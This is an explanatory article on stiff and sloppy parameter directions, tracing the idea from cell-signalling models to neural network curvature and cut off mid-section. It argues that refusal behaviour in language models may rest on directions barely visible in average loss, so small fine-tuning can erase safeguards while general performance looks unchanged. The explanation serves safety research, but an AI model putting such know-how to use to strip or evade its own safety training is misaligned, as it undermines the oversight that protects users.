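# Sloppy parameter directions and the fragility of safety behavior to small weight changes

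## What are stiff and sloppy parameter directions?

A sloppy parameter direction is a combination of changes to a model's parameters that barely alters the model's predictions, even when the changes are large. Along a stiff direction, even small changes alter the predictions a lot. Physicists introduced the terms in the early 2000s while fitting models of chemical signaling in cells. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other models, including neural networks.

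This pattern matters for AI safety because safety training is fragile. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a little more training, or changing a small, chosen set of weights, can remove the refusals while preserving much of the model's general ability. The refusals may depend on directions that look negligible if you measure only average performance. Testing this idea requires terms from machine learning and the theory of sloppy models.

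A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. Together they are the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. A parameter direction is a combination of weight changes in fixed proportions, and moving a model farther along it makes all of those changes larger by the same factor.

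The loss measures prediction error. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. The average loss is the mean of this error over typical text or tasks, and training lowers it by changing the weights in small steps.

After the main training, developers train the model for safety by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers that raters prefer. Whatever this training adds is the model's safety behavior. Most experiments on its fragility look at one part of it, the refusal of harmful requests. They measure the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test requests that the model either doesn't refuse or answers harmfully, depending on the judge. A judge that searches for phrases like "I cannot" counts a rambling non-answer as a successful attack, while one that checks for harmful content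 does not.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It is called benign when the data contain nothing harmful. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular form that needs fewer computing resources, and it restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries, while a rank-8 change to it is the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total.

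### The local formula

Take a model whose weights θ* sit at a minimum of the loss L, and move them by a small displacement d. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes, because the slope at a minimum is zero. What remains to second order is

L(θ* + d) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ dᵀH d,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, vₙ with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ. Write the displacement as a sum of steps along them, d = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. The cross terms drop out, and

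loss increase ≈ ½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … + λₙaₙ²).

Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its own eigenvector. Stiff directions have large eigenvalues and sloppy directions have tiny ones. Because the displacement enters squared, an eigenvalue a million times smaller means that the weights can move a thousand times as far for the same increase in loss. Surfaces of equal loss are ellipsoids, short along the stiff axes and very long along the sloppy ones. (A real network seldom sits at an exact minimum, and then a slope term comes on top.)

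Unlike the Hessian, which requires correct answers, the Fisher information matrix F can be computed from only inputs and the model's own output probabilities p(x|θ). Its entry Fᵢⱼ is the average, over outputs x drawn from the model, of (∂log p/∂θᵢ)(∂log p/∂θⱼ). F measures how fast the output distribution changes as the weights move. For a small weight change d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, grows as ½ dᵀF d. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that in a least-squares fit with unit noise, the two matrices are equal when the model matches the data exactly. Otherwise they differ by a term that involves the remaining errors.

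### Two decays that look like one

Suppose a sample holds equal amounts of two radioactive substances, and a detector records only the combined signal y(t) = e^(−γ₁t) + e^(−γ₂t). The task is to recover the decay rates γ₁ and γ₂. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* (2006), worked out the Hessian for this kind of problem. They spaced the measurements evenly in the logarithm of time and took the logarithms of the rates as parameters. Differentiating each exponential with respect to its log rate gives −γt e^(−γt), and integrating the products of these derivatives gives Hessian entries proportional to

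γᵢγⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)².

With rates of 1 and 1.1, the two diagonal entries are 0.25 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.2494. By symmetry, one eigenvector raises both log rates equally, with eigenvalue 0.4994, and the other raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, with eigenvalue 0.00057. The ratio of the eigenvalues is about 880, and its square root is about 30. Raising both rates by 0.01 percent therefore changes the signal roughly as much as raising one and lowering the other by 0.3 percent. The data determine the sum of the log rates, in effect the average speed of decay, but constrain their difference only weakly.

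The quadratic formula is accurate only for small parameter changes, and in this example it fails quickly. Moving the rates apart to 0.74 and 1.48 makes the true loss about sixteen times the quadratic estimate. Moving them the other way raises the loss slightly, then brings it back to exactly zero when the two rates have swapped values. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes the same symmetry as a fold in the surface of possible predictions, which doubles back on itself along the line where the rates are equal. Such errors are especially likely along sloppy directions, because the quadratic term is small there and higher-order terms constrain the parameters instead. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) makes this point with a cell model in which the quadratic approximation badly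 overstated the uncertainty of a prediction.

More decays make the problem far worse. For a mixture of twelve real radionuclides, Waterfall and colleagues found that each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was 10¹⁰ times smaller than the largest, even though they had assumed the correct model and complete data. The sloppiness arises because the decay curves have similar shapes, so a change in one rate can make up for a change in another.

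### Seventeen models of living cells

Research on sloppy parameter directions began with a 48-parameter model of how a line of rat cells responds to growth factors. Kevin Brown and colleagues fitted it to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the 95 percent confidence interval of every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions of how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

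*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this was an isolated case by examining seventeen published models of systems such as circadian rhythms, metabolism and cell signaling. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each one, the team measured the average change in the molecules' time courses as the parameters moved away from their published values, and computed the Hessian of that change. The eigenvalues spanned many powers of ten in every model, and more than six in all but one. They were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no gap divided the important directions from the unimportant ones. Most eigenvectors mixed many parameters rather than lining up with a single one.

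More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely they could estimate each model's parameters from ideal simulated data, with a hundred data points per parameter and 10 percent error on each point. In most of the models, many parameters would still have had an uncertainty above 100 percent.

Measuring parameters one by one is a poor substitute for fitting them together. For example, the growth-factor model predicts the activity of a protein called ERK when a drug blocks one branch of the network. This prediction involves 24 of the model's 48 parameters, and an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25 percent to match the precision of the collective fit. If any one of about 18 of them were left uncertain over a 1,000-fold range and the rest were measured that precisely, the prediction would be useless, even though every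 parameter would be better known than after the collective fit. Uncertain parameters don't spoil the prediction as long as their errors lie along sloppy directions. But an arbitrary error in one parameter usually has some component along a stiff direction, and even a small component is enough to spoil it.

A large number of parameters does not by itself make a model sloppy. Waterfall and colleagues also considered fitting a plane through the origin in 48 dimensions to 68 points, the same counts as in the cell model, and found that the eigenvalues stay close together. Each coefficient of the plane multiplies its own column of data, so when the points scatter without much structure, changing one coefficient cannot make up for a change in another.

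### Sloppy does not mean unidentifiable

Sloppiness and identifiability are separate ideas. Sloppiness describes the ratios between eigenvalues, which aren't part of either definition of identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable when perfect, noise-free data would fix its parameters. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) calls a model practically identifiable when finite and noisy records fix them "to useful precision". Gutenkunst and colleagues advised modelers to focus on predictions and worry less about parameters, and some readers confused the two ideas when they concluded that nobody can estimate a sloppy model's parameters at all.

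Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, checked six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter one, and found all six at least locally structurally identifiable. They then simulated a few well-designed experiments with noisy data on a fourteen-step biochemical pathway with sixteen parameters, which reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7 percent and the worst to 10.5 percent. The pathway was still sloppy by their criterion, which is that the smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of the largest. Estimates can improve without the model becoming less sloppy because halving every axis of the confidence ellipsoid makes every estimate twice as precise but leaves the ellipsoid just as elongated. In a six-gene network, experiments chosen to minimize sloppiness gave worse estimates than experiments chosen to raise the smallest eigenvalue, with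 average confidence intervals of 22.8 percent compared with 16.9 percent.

Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, investigated what makes models sloppy. The Hessian of a least-squares fit is approximately SᵀS, where each row of S lists how strongly one measurement responds to each parameter. When they filled S with independent random numbers, for 30 parameters and 100 measurements, the eigenvalues covered just under one power of ten. Dense sampling in time makes neighboring rows nearly identical, and that alone widened the spectrum to about four powers of ten. Adding large differences between experiments, and measurements that respond to only a few parameters, widened it to about six, with the even spacing seen in published models. They then used a search algorithm to choose 54 of 53,040 possible measurements on a 29-parameter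 gene network, which shrank the spectrum to 1.74 powers of ten. Sloppiness therefore depends on both the model and the set of measurements. Gutenkunst and colleagues had acknowledged this in their paper, although the word "universally" in its title suggested otherwise.

Experiments chosen to pin down every parameter can also make a simplified model predict worse. In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) took five experiments that another group had designed to pin down all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10 percent. They generated the data from a more detailed model with 70 parameters instead of real cells. The 48-parameter model could no longer fit, and its squared error, which should have been about 7,000, never fell below 96,000. The parameters were still fairly well constrained,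 to within about 40 percent by their estimate, but the model had lost its predictive power because the new experiments were sensitive to chemical details it left out. The size of this effect in real cells is unknown because everything was simulated, but it is plausible that a simplified model stops predicting well once it is fitted to measurements that depend on the details it omits.

Sloppiness still gets confused with practical unidentifiability. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for systems biologists, equates the two, while *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) rejects inferring one from the other. This dispute hardly matters for neural networks, since nobody is trying to recover a true set of weights. The distinction between relative and absolute size is still important, because a direction whose eigenvalue is minute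 next to the stiffest one can noticeably change some behavior if the weights move far enough.

### Whose units?

Eigenvalues also depend on how the parameters are expressed. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of a rate constant in hertz. Expressing it in kilohertz multiplies its row and column in the Fisher matrix by 1,000, which changes the eigenvalues but not the model's predictions. In general, if new parameters φ replace θ, the Fisher matrix F becomes JᵀFJ, where J contains the derivatives of θ with respect to φ. A suitable J can turn any Fisher matrix without zero eigenvalues into the identity at a given point, which removes the sloppiness there.

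Waterfall and colleagues do this for polynomials. If a polynomial fitted between 0 and 1 is written in the powers 1, x, x², x³ and so on, its coefficients are sloppy because the higher powers have similar shapes, flat near zero and steep near one. Rewriting it as a sum of shifted Legendre polynomials, which have distinct shapes, leaves the fitted curve unchanged but makes the Hessian the identity matrix.

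Taking logarithms of the parameters removes the effect of units. A change of units multiplies a rate constant by a fixed factor, which only adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves derivatives unchanged. Systems biologists therefore study relative changes. Gutenkunst and colleagues also rescaled every concentration and rate constant in the growth-factor model to one, and the eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude. However, logarithms do not determine which combinations of parameters to use, and they cannot be applied directly to neural network weights, which can be negative.

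Another answer is to replace the eigenvalues with a quantity that does not depend on how the model is parameterized. The predictions a model can make, across all values of its parameters, form a surface in the space of possible data, and the widths of that surface are such a quantity. In sloppy models, the widths shrink by a roughly constant factor from one dimension to the next, a shape that Quinn and colleagues call a hyperribbon. When the parameters are expressed as logarithms, the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues approximate these widths well, which is some evidence that the systems-biology results were not an artifact of the units chosen.

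Gutenkunst and colleagues had a more practical defense. Experiments and evolution both act on the original parameters, such as binding strengths and reaction rates, which is a reason to prefer those coordinates to arbitrary ones. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, formalize this idea with two measures of distance on the same parameter space. The effect metric g is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a parameter change alters the outcome. The intervention metric h measures how finely someone can set the parameters. A change of coordinates transforms both metrics in the same way, so the eigenvalues of h⁻¹g stay the same. The usual analysis uses only g, which amounts to assuming that every parameter is equally easy to adjust.

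Chvykov and Hoel's example is again a sum of two exponentials, this time for two species of bacteria dying under two antibiotics, with only the total population visible. If each drug acts mainly on one species, treating the species separately is the most informative description at intermediate measurement times. In a second version, each drug affects both species almost equally. Random variation in the doses then shifts the sum of the death rates about seven times as much as their difference, so the difference is hard to control as well as hard to infer from the total population. With these drugs, the two-species description is not the most informative at any time scale they tried.

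For a language model, the interventions are the weight changes that a training run or an attacker can make. Ordinary distance in weight space treats every weight as equally easy to change. This describes adding equal amounts of random noise to every weight fairly well, but it describes fine-tuning poorly, because the training data determine which direction the weights move.

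## Are neural networks sloppy?

Trained neural networks are sloppy in a loose sense, because they have a few stiff directions and very many sloppy ones. Their spectra aren't quite like those of the cell models, though, because a gap often separates the largest eigenvalues from the rest.

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found this gap in networks small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. In one experiment, they trained networks with 18 to 434 parameters to tell two clouds of points apart. Two eigenvalues were large, and the others clustered around zero. Larger networks had more eigenvalues near zero but still only two large ones, whose values increased when the clouds overlapped more. The data seemed to determine the stiff directions, while extra parameters mostly added sloppy ones.

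Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, extended the measurements to image classifiers with more than ten million parameters. At the random starting weights, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum, but they disappeared within the first 1 percent of training. Large isolated eigenvalues soon appeared, but they were almost absent in networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch of examples. The architecture therefore affects the stiff directions too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, summarize these and other measurements, including Vardan Papyan's, as showing that a classifier with k classes typically has about k dominant eigenvalues and a language model has a few tens.

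### Three matrices called curvature

Papers on this subject measure the Hessian, the Fisher information matrix or a shortcut called the empirical Fisher, and the three can differ. The true Fisher averages products of gradients over answers drawn from the model, while the empirical Fisher uses only the answers in the dataset. The empirical Fisher is popular because ordinary training already computes the gradients for those answers.

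The empirical Fisher can differ greatly from the Hessian and the true Fisher, even in a classifier with two possible answers and a single weight. Let the weight be the log-odds of the correct answer, and let p be the probability the model assigns to that answer. The Hessian and the true Fisher are then both p(1 − p), while the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². If the model is confidently right, with p = 0.99, the Hessian and the true Fisher are 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, about a hundred times smaller. If it is confidently wrong, with p = 0.01, the first two are unchanged but the empirical Fisher is 0.98, about a hundred times larger. The empirical Fisher can therefore make a direction look much sloppier than it is when computed on examples the model has already learned well.

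In a deep network, the Hessian also differs from the true Fisher. The Hessian has an extra term for the curvature of the log-odds with respect to the weights. This term can make some of the Hessian's eigenvalues negative, which is impossible for either version of the Fisher.

### Measuring curvature without storing the matrix

The Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill roughly 200 exabytes. But a computer can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector v without ever forming the matrix. One way is to nudge the weights a small distance ε in each direction along v and compare the gradients:

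Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

This costs about as much as two gradient computations. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, the method that Ghorbani and colleagues brought to large networks, builds a picture of the spectrum from such products:

1. Choose a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian.
2. Remove from the result whatever lies along the earlier vectors, rescale it, and multiply again.
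3. After m rounds, use the numbers collected along the way to write down a small m by m matrix, which is the Hessian restricted to the directions visited.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the small matrix. The squared first entry of each of its eigenvectors estimates the share of the full spectrum near that eigenvalue.
5. Repeat from new random vectors and average.

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, whose exact spectrum they could compute. With 90 rounds and ten random starts, the total area between the estimated and exact curves was only 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve.

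Such accuracy is not feasible for the largest models, because step 2 requires storing many vectors that are each as large as the model. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, skipped most of that step for a 70-billion-parameter model. Rounding errors then make the procedure find the same eigenvalues repeatedly, so Granziol stopped after ten rounds. The resulting ten values, which stand for 70 billion eigenvalues, locate the extremes fairly well but do not distinguish the sloppy directions from one another.

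The measured spectrum also depends on the size of the nudge, ε. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) found clear outliers in a 160-million-parameter language model only when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Outside that range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, because a smaller ε amplifies rounding errors and a larger one averages the curvature over too wide a region.

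Sampling reduces the computation needed to estimate the Fisher. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, studied an image classifier with about 270,000 weights and ten classes. They computed the gradient of each class's log-probability on 1,500 images, for a total of 15,000 gradients. The inner products between these gradients form a 15,000 by 15,000 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the sampled Fisher. This method misses at least 255,000 directions because no sampled gradient has a component along them. For larger models, researchers first compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers with a random projection. This roughly preserves the inner products, but its errors can be larger than the smallest eigenvalues, and the compressed numbers no longer correspond to individual weights.

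Other methods simplify the matrix itself. Block-wise estimates keep the curvature within each layer and set the curvature between layers to zero. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) goes a step further. For one layer, let a be the vector of incoming signals and g the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is then the product of g and a, and K-FAC approximates the layer's block of the Fisher as

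E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ],

where E is an average over examples and ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors have about 34 million in total. K-FAC therefore discards all curvature between layers, and it also ignores any tendency of particular inputs to occur with particular gradients. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but estimates the eigenvalues along them afresh.

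Researchers disagree about how much the missing curvature between layers matters. Granziol and Juarev multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and then by its within-layer blocks alone. The average relative error was 0.94, and the cosine similarity of the results was only 0.31, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. (If the curvature between layers were as strong as the curvature within them, 28 equal layers would give a similarity of about 0.19.) For a coding model fine-tuned for the test, the error was 1.21 and the similarity was near zero, although two vectors consisting mostly of numerical noise would give much the same result. In contrast, *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites reports of nearly block-diagonal Hessians in two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. Both findings could be right,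 because the 27 blocks that link a layer to the others can together outweigh the layer's own block even if each is weak. Either way, few people have checked how accurate K-FAC's approximation is for large models.

### Spectra of language models

The most complete Hessian spectrum of a language model comes from a very small, simplified GPT described in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026). The model learned to shift each letter of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet, a task easy enough to allow a full Hessian analysis. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most were near zero.

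The spectrum of Granziol's 70-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek's R1, has the same general shape. On both Wikipedia text and news articles, one of the ten Lanczos values was close to zero and carried almost all the spectral weight, while the other nine together carried less than a billionth. Multiplying their share by the number of parameters gives about 50 strongly curved directions on the Wikipedia text and about 25 on the news articles. These counts are rough because each rests on a single random vector, but they agree with the "few tens" that Zhou and colleagues give.

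Some of the strongest curvatures were negative. On the Wikipedia text the extremes were about −82,000 and +21,000, so the model was not at a minimum of its loss on that text. In another model, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the negative curvatures disappeared when Granziol used more of the Pile, Pythia's training text. They persisted on a separate Wikipedia sample, which Granziol treats as unseen data although the Pile includes Wikipedia. Granziol and Juarev also found large negative curvatures in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and took them as evidence that the model had not memorized the test text. Their explanation is hard to test because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the model was trained on.

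Whether a direction is stiff or sloppy depends on the dataset, because the choice of text can change the shape of the spectrum. When Granziol fed random data to a trained language model, the spectrum had a large peak near zero and no outliers. News articles produced outliers and a long tail, and more articles produced more outliers.

### How far the analogy goes

Bauer and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their image classifier were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the cell models, but only below the top few. After training to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network had about ten stiff directions, one for each class. Below them, the density of eigenvalues was nearly proportional to 1/λ, which puts about the same number in every power of ten. This even tail covered thousands of dimensions and developed during training.

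Other measurements fit the classical pattern less closely. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* that the spectra of well-trained networks follow a power law. Under a power law, the eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale only when their density falls as 1/λ. If the density falls faster, they cluster toward the small end.

Networks also have directions that are redundant rather than sloppy. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, passes positive signals on unchanged and blocks negative ones. Doubling all of its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output exactly the same for every input, which creates a zero eigenvalue at a minimum of the loss. Granziol could not determine how much of the 70-billion-parameter model's peak was exactly zero. On the news articles, the peak was at about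 10⁻⁶, only about ten times the precision of the arithmetic. The distinction matters for safety because a direction that never changes any output cannot affect refusals, whereas one with a tiny average effect might.

Classical sloppy models and large neural networks differ most deeply in what they can fit. The classical models are inflexible, so their possible predictions form a thin hyperribbon. Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so their possible predictions fill the space. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, point out that training still explores only a small part of that space. They recount experiments on image classifiers with 0.6 to 50 million weights, in which 50 dimensions captured 98 percent of the structure in the distances between the networks' predictions during training. They conclude that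 this low dimensionality must come from the task, not from a limit on what the networks can represent.

### Sloppy data

Mao and colleagues propose that neural networks are sloppy because their data are sloppy. They measured how strongly the features of real data vary together, using image pixels, sound spectrograms and a language model's internal representation of text. In all three, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix covered a very wide range and were spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A few patterns, such as the overall brightness of an image, account for most of the variation, and each further pattern accounts for less.

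In a linear model, the Hessian inherits this decay directly. If the prediction is wᵀx and the loss is half the mean squared error, differentiating twice gives H = XᵀX/n, where the rows of X are the n inputs. This is the correlation matrix of the inputs, so the two spectra are identical.

The decay also limits what training can learn. With learning rate α, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along eigenvector i by 1 − αλᵢ. Suppose that λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)/2), so each eigenvalue is about 0.6 times the one before, and that α is just under 1. After 10,000 steps, the error has fallen by more than about two-thirds along only the first 19 or so directions, and has barely changed along much later ones, however many weights the model has.

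The argument is less direct for deep networks. Under K-FAC's formula, the eigenvalues of a layer's Fisher block are products of the eigenvalues of the two factors, one of which is the correlation matrix of the layer's inputs. This suggests how the decay could carry over. Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that the spectrum of the inputs is closely related to the spectra of the Hessian and Fisher in general deep networks.

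Sloppy input data fully explain the spectrum of a linear model, but probably only part of the spectrum of a deep network. When Bauer and colleagues kept the same images but shuffled their labels, the network still reached perfect accuracy, yet its spectrum changed in the opposite way, with training producing more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the smallest ones. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) describes networks trained on artificial inputs that varied almost equally in every direction, and their training paths were low-dimensional too. Mao and colleagues' own theory allows for this, because it also takes into account the size of the initial weights and the number of training steps. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, offers a different explanation, which treats a network as a slightly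 altered version of a highly symmetric one. The symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be equal or zero, and breaking it produces the observed clusters and outliers.

### Does learning happen in the stiff directions?

If almost all directions barely affect the loss, training might use only the few that affect it strongly. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found apparent support for this idea in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Early in training, nearly all of the gradient came to lie in the span of the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. That subspace then changed little over hundreds of steps, while the span of the next k eigenvectors changed quickly. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's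 squared length. So if nearly all of that squared length lies in the top subspace, steps confined to it should lower the loss almost as much.

Zhou and colleagues repeated an earlier test of this prediction on a two-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as it learned to classify the sentiment of sentences. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update in the top two directions, but it continued to fall when they removed that part and kept the remainder, which they call the bulk. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes the same result in image classifiers, though training only in the bulk from the start was often unstable at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the result to training in which several machines work separately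 and periodically average their weights.

Both findings can be true if the loss surface is shaped like a ravine with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Take the loss 50x² − 0.05y, where x is the position across the ravine and y the position along it. The noise in SGD repeatedly pushes the weights off the floor, say to x = 0.01. There the slope is 1 across the ravine and 0.05 along it, so more than 99 percent of the gradient's squared length points across. Returning to the floor lowers the loss by only 0.005, and the next noisy step undoes it. Moving one unit along the floor lowers the loss by 0.05, even though the curvature in that direction is zero, and that progress lasts.

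The learning rate matters in this picture because too long a step overshoots and climbs the opposite wall. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the largest step that still lowers the expected loss, separately for updates confined to the top subspace and updates confined to the bulk. Which limit is larger depends on how closely the gradient aligns with the top subspace.

Zhou and colleagues also scaled the two parts of the update separately. Enlarging the top part made the loss spike without speeding up training. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling both made it diverge. They used this result to design a training method that trained language models of 72 and 134 million parameters about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard method. For these models, they estimated the top directions from recent updates rather than from the Hessian, so these runs are weaker evidence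 about curvature than the runs on the small Transformer. Still, the experiments all indicate that training can move the weights along low-curvature directions and learn something by doing so.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) seems to contradict this, because training restricted to the "bulk" made no progress. But that paper defines the bulk differently, as the directions in which a change to the initial weights survives training almost unaltered. In the same experiments, training succeeded in much smaller subspaces, of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, with little increase in final test loss. A network can therefore learn in relatively few directions, as long as they are not just the stiffest ones.

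## How can a direction be negligible for average loss and still decide a rare behavior?

If one input in a thousand calls for a certain behavior, those inputs get a thousandth of the weight in the average loss and in any curvature computed from it. A direction can therefore be sloppy for the dataset as a whole even if it is stiff for the task those inputs represent.

The Fisher information matrix makes this easy to see, because it is an average over inputs. Suppose that a fraction ε of the inputs belong to a rare task and the rest to common tasks. Then

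F_average = (1 − ε) F_common + ε F_rare.

The rare task could be refusing harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates a matrix of this kind, a safety Fisher, from harmful prompts paired with refusals.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let ε be 0.001, and let u and v be perpendicular eigenvectors of both matrices.

| | Common tasks | Rare task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
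| Curvature along u | 100 | 1 | 99.9 |
| Curvature along v | 0.001 | 50 | 0.051 |
| Loss increase from moving 0.3 along v | 0.00005 | 2.25 | 0.002 |

For the rare task, v is stiffer than u, even though it looks sloppy in the average loss, which curves about 2,000 times less along v than along u. The last row uses the quadratic formula, which gives ½ × 50 × 0.3² = 2.25 for the rare task. A loss increase of 2.25 divides the probability of the correct answer by about 9.5. If the model used to give that answer 95 percent of the time, it would now give it about 10 percent of the time, while the average loss would rise by only 0.002.

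A large rise in the rare loss can leave the average loss almost unchanged even where the quadratic formula does not apply, because the average is (1 − ε) times the common loss plus ε times the rare loss. With ε = 0.001, if the average loss rises by 0.002 and the common loss has not fallen, the rare loss can have risen by as much as 2. If the common loss has fallen, the rare loss can have risen by more. For example, fine-tuning that lowered the common loss by 0.003 and raised the rare loss by 2.25 would lower the average loss, so it would look like an improvement.

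The two tasks don't need to share eigenvectors either. Suppose the rare task has a single stiff direction, with curvature 50, halfway between u and v. The average curvature along v would be only 0.026, but moving 0.3 along v would add 1.1 to the rare loss.

However, a rare behavior does not always depend on directions that are sloppy for the average loss. If the rare task were stiff only along u, where the common tasks are also stiff, any move that damaged it would also damage them and raise the average loss. Refusals could involve both kinds of direction. A model has to understand a harmful request to refuse it, and ordinary tasks require understanding too. But the step from understanding to refusing might use weights that have little effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

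Another problem is that researchers estimate curvature from a limited number of texts. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a method that confines fine-tuning to low-curvature directions, estimates curvature from 256 web texts in some experiments. If one text in a thousand belonged to the rare task, a random sample of that size would include none 77 percent of the time. In the invented example, the estimated curvature along v would then be 0.001, about fifty times too small. If the sample included a single rare text, the estimate would be almost four times too large.

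### New experiments can expose neglected details

The same thing happens in classical sloppy models. When several experiments with independent noise measure one system, their Fisher matrices add, so a parameter combination that has no visible effect in one experiment is stiff in the combined matrix if another experiment responds to it strongly. For example, White and colleagues explain that each of the five experiments meant to pin down the growth-factor model leaves some combinations undetermined, but these differ between experiments, so the five together constrain them all.

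The 48-parameter model leaves out detail by treating each enzyme reaction as a single step, a standard approximation in biochemistry. White and colleagues' 70-parameter model splits each reaction into binding and conversion. They chose the rate constants so that the approximation would be off by at most 10 percent for any one reaction, and both models could fit the original measurements. In the five new experiments, though, about 60 parameter combinations of the detailed model had effects larger than the measurement noise. A model with 48 parameters cannot reproduce 60 independent effects, which explains why it fitted the new data so badly.

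This was hard to predict from the original experiments' eigenvalues. The detailed model's 70 eigenvalues had no clear gap after the largest 48, and the 22 smallest did not correspond to the added reaction steps.

White and colleagues saw the same problem in real data from mice. In the original 19 experiments, the animals received radiation in two unequal doses, and the number of surviving cells in the intestinal lining depended on which dose came first. A six-parameter model of DNA repair explained this effect, with an estimated model error of 0.76 times the measurement noise. White and colleagues then added seven repeats and nine experiments chosen to pin down the parameters. The estimated error rose to 2.0 times the noise, and the refitted model no longer predicted the effect of dose order. One possible reason is that repair proceeds at several rates, which the first experiments did not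 reveal.

In these fits, each new measurement counts fully toward the squared error, so a bad misfit is obvious. But a complete failure on a rare task can change a language model's average loss too little to notice, so someone has to test that task separately to find the failure.

### Removing the flat directions from a language model

Memorized text is a useful rare behavior for testing this idea on a real model, because each memorized passage matters for very few inputs. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature parts of the MLP weights in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. MLPs are the parts of each layer that process every position in the text separately.

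They first ran about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model to estimate the curvature with K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, this gives two sets of eigenvectors, qⱼ for the incoming signals and pᵢ for the gradients at the output. Any weight matrix can then be written as a sum of simple components,

W = Σ cᵢⱼ pᵢqⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀW qⱼ.

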